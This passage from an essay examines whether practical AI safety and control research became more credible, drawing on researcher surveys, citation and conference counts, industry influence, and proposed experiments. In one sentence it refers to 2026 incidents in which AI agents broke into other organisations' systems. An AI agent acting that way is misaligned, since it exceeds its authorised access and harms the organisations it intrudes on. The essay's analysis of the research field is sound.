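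A low response rate matters if people with strong opinions are more likely to reply. Suppose researchers who wanted more safety work were twice as likely to take part as everyone else. The true share *p* of researchers who wanted more safety work would then satisfy 2*p* / (1 + *p*) = 0.7, so it would be about 54%, still a narrow majority.

The same survey also included a question about the problem at the centre of control research, summarising Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask and still not give them what they wanted. Of those who answered in 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many apparently agreed with Christiano about the problem and with Ord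 about when to start working on it.

When Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding the research, 55% said this was true to a large extent or almost entirely. The wording left open whose concerns were meant, so the result isn't a judgment of safety researchers.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London objected to surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction, because they thought such questions treat researchers as prophets and hide their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to answer a broader set of questions, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% is the share who started the survey, and about 5.3% finished it.

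Respondents answered one survey question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Alignment or control came up in 4% of answers and existential risk in 3%. The share mentioning existential risk was about the same in universities and industry, according to Responsible AI UK's summary of the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

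Non-response can't change this result much. If people who worried most about existential risk were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true figure would be about 7%. Interpreting the result is harder. O'Donovan and colleagues saw it as a correction to the safety field's interest in long-term dangers, but people whose greatest worry is something else may also worry about those dangers.

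In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone could hold both opinions and still name misinformation if asked for only one worry. The two surveys therefore differ less on what researchers believe than their headlines suggest.

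Both are also getting old. Katja Grace said that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Even those answers would predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

### Concern is different from respect

None of these answers shows that AI researchers respect safety research. A person may want more of it because the existing work is excellent and deserves more money, or because it is so poor that it needs to be started again. Summerfield and colleagues, for example, criticised studies of AI scheming but take the danger seriously enough to work at a government institute that tests for it.

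Differences in how familiar respondents are with AI safety make survey answers even harder to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the field's main ideas, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. Learning about the research may persuade people, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it, and those who found it unconvincing may have stopped early. Distinguishing between these explanations would require surveying the same researchers before and after they read some of the work.

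The *Expert Survey* (2025) comes closer to measuring respect. It asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security on importance and tractability, meaning how likely work on them is to make progress. An area rated high on importance and low on tractability would be a problem that people take seriously but don't expect anyone to solve soon. However, these ratings are opinions about where to work next, not about the quality of existing work.

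Citations give some indirect evidence of the field's credibility. ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so other researchers are evidently reading the work. But scientists also cite a paper because they disagree with it, because its subject is fashionable or because its authors are famous. Google's safety articles averaged about 200 citations each in ETO's newer data, probably partly because of Google's name and resources.

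Acceptance at conferences is a more direct judgement, since reviewers decide whether each paper is good enough. The LessWrong count shows that they accepted over 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, but not how many they rejected. If authors submitted 100 times as many, reviewers may think no better of the subject than before. One of the conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejected submissions, so somebody could compare its acceptance rates for safety papers and others.

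### Two views of closer ties to industry

Most of the growth in safety research at conferences has come from outside the established field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a safety organisation or funder on the list used for the LessWrong count. By 2026, this was true of 150 of the 954 papers whose full text could be checked, or 16%. The list will have missed some connections, but probably not enough to change the pattern.

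This is what supporters of practical work hoped for. Once language models were widely available, a student with no interest in superintelligence could study how to interpret or mislead one. Researchers could also collaborate with people at companies. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had an author on 107, which suggests its staff often help with research that others lead. OpenAI had an author on 74 and Anthropic on 51. A researcher at a company can explain which failures matter in practice and may be able to run an experiment that no university could afford.

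Critics see the same ties as a way for companies to choose which problems researchers study. Most respondents to a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry had too much influence over priorities for AI research. Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies' papers on generative AI had about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the six universities, although the universities had published more than twice as many papers. The difference may be larger, because their data seem to have missed the roughly 13,000 citations to the main InstructGPT paper.

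Companies can have this effect without forbidding anything. A student who wants a job at one of them will probably choose a subject that company cares about. A researcher who depends on a company's models can study only what the company lets people access, and may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it. It can be hard to tell whose problem a researcher is solving, as in the argument about whether RLHF helped safety or sales.

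The topics at the three conferences don't fit the simplest version of this criticism, that commercial interests alone decide what people study. Interpretability, which involves reading a network's internal activity, is the largest area, though companies have so far made little money from it. If the criticism were right, there would probably be less interpretability research and more on preventing attacks. Private donors also influence the field. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder.

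However, Strauss and colleagues found little published work on addictive chatbots, copyright or errors that could lead to lawsuits. These are roughly the gaps one would expect if companies had too much influence. The two views are compatible, because companies can bring evidence and recruits to the parts of the field they find useful and still leave other parts short of both.

### How to measure the effect on credibility

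Control research became more practical, more common and more widely supported over the same ten years, but these counts and surveys don't show that practical work made it more credible. Language models could have caused all three changes by giving researchers something to experiment on, attracting people to AI in general, and making the dangers easier to imagine. To test whether practical work had an effect of its own, someone would have to vary how practical the research was while keeping everything else the same.

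An experiment could test whether the setting of a study affects how credible machine learning researchers find it. A team would test a single control method in three settings: a gridworld, an open-weight coding model and the training of a commercial product. It would write up each test in the same style and remove author and company names. Each researcher would read one report, chosen at random, and say whether the work was sound and whether they would build on it. They would answer separately whether the problem matters.

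Suppose 30% of readers would build on the gridworld version and 40% on the coding version. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team would need about 350 readers for each version, or about 1,050 for all three. If 5.3% of those invited finished, as in the London survey, the team would have to invite about 20,000 people, only a fifth of the number O'Donovan and colleagues invited.

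Such an experiment would measure how people judge one piece of research on one day. Credibility also depends on whether results hold up for years, which a second study could examine. A company could offer outside researchers access to its training system and records of how people use its products. If it had more qualified applicants than places, it could choose among them at random and, three years later, compare those who got access with those who didn't.

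Reviewers would rate everyone's papers without knowing who had won, and the team would count citations from people outside safety research. The team would also record which subjects the winners studied and whether they published anything the company disliked. If the winners' work earned better ratings and covered as wide a range of problems as the losers' work, that would support the case for closer ties. If it earned better ratings but shifted towards the company's own concerns, both sides would be partly right.

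The main difficulty is the small sample. With 40 researchers in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of papers that reviewers would build on. To detect smaller effects, several companies would have to run the same lottery, pool their results, and agree in advance not to block publication.
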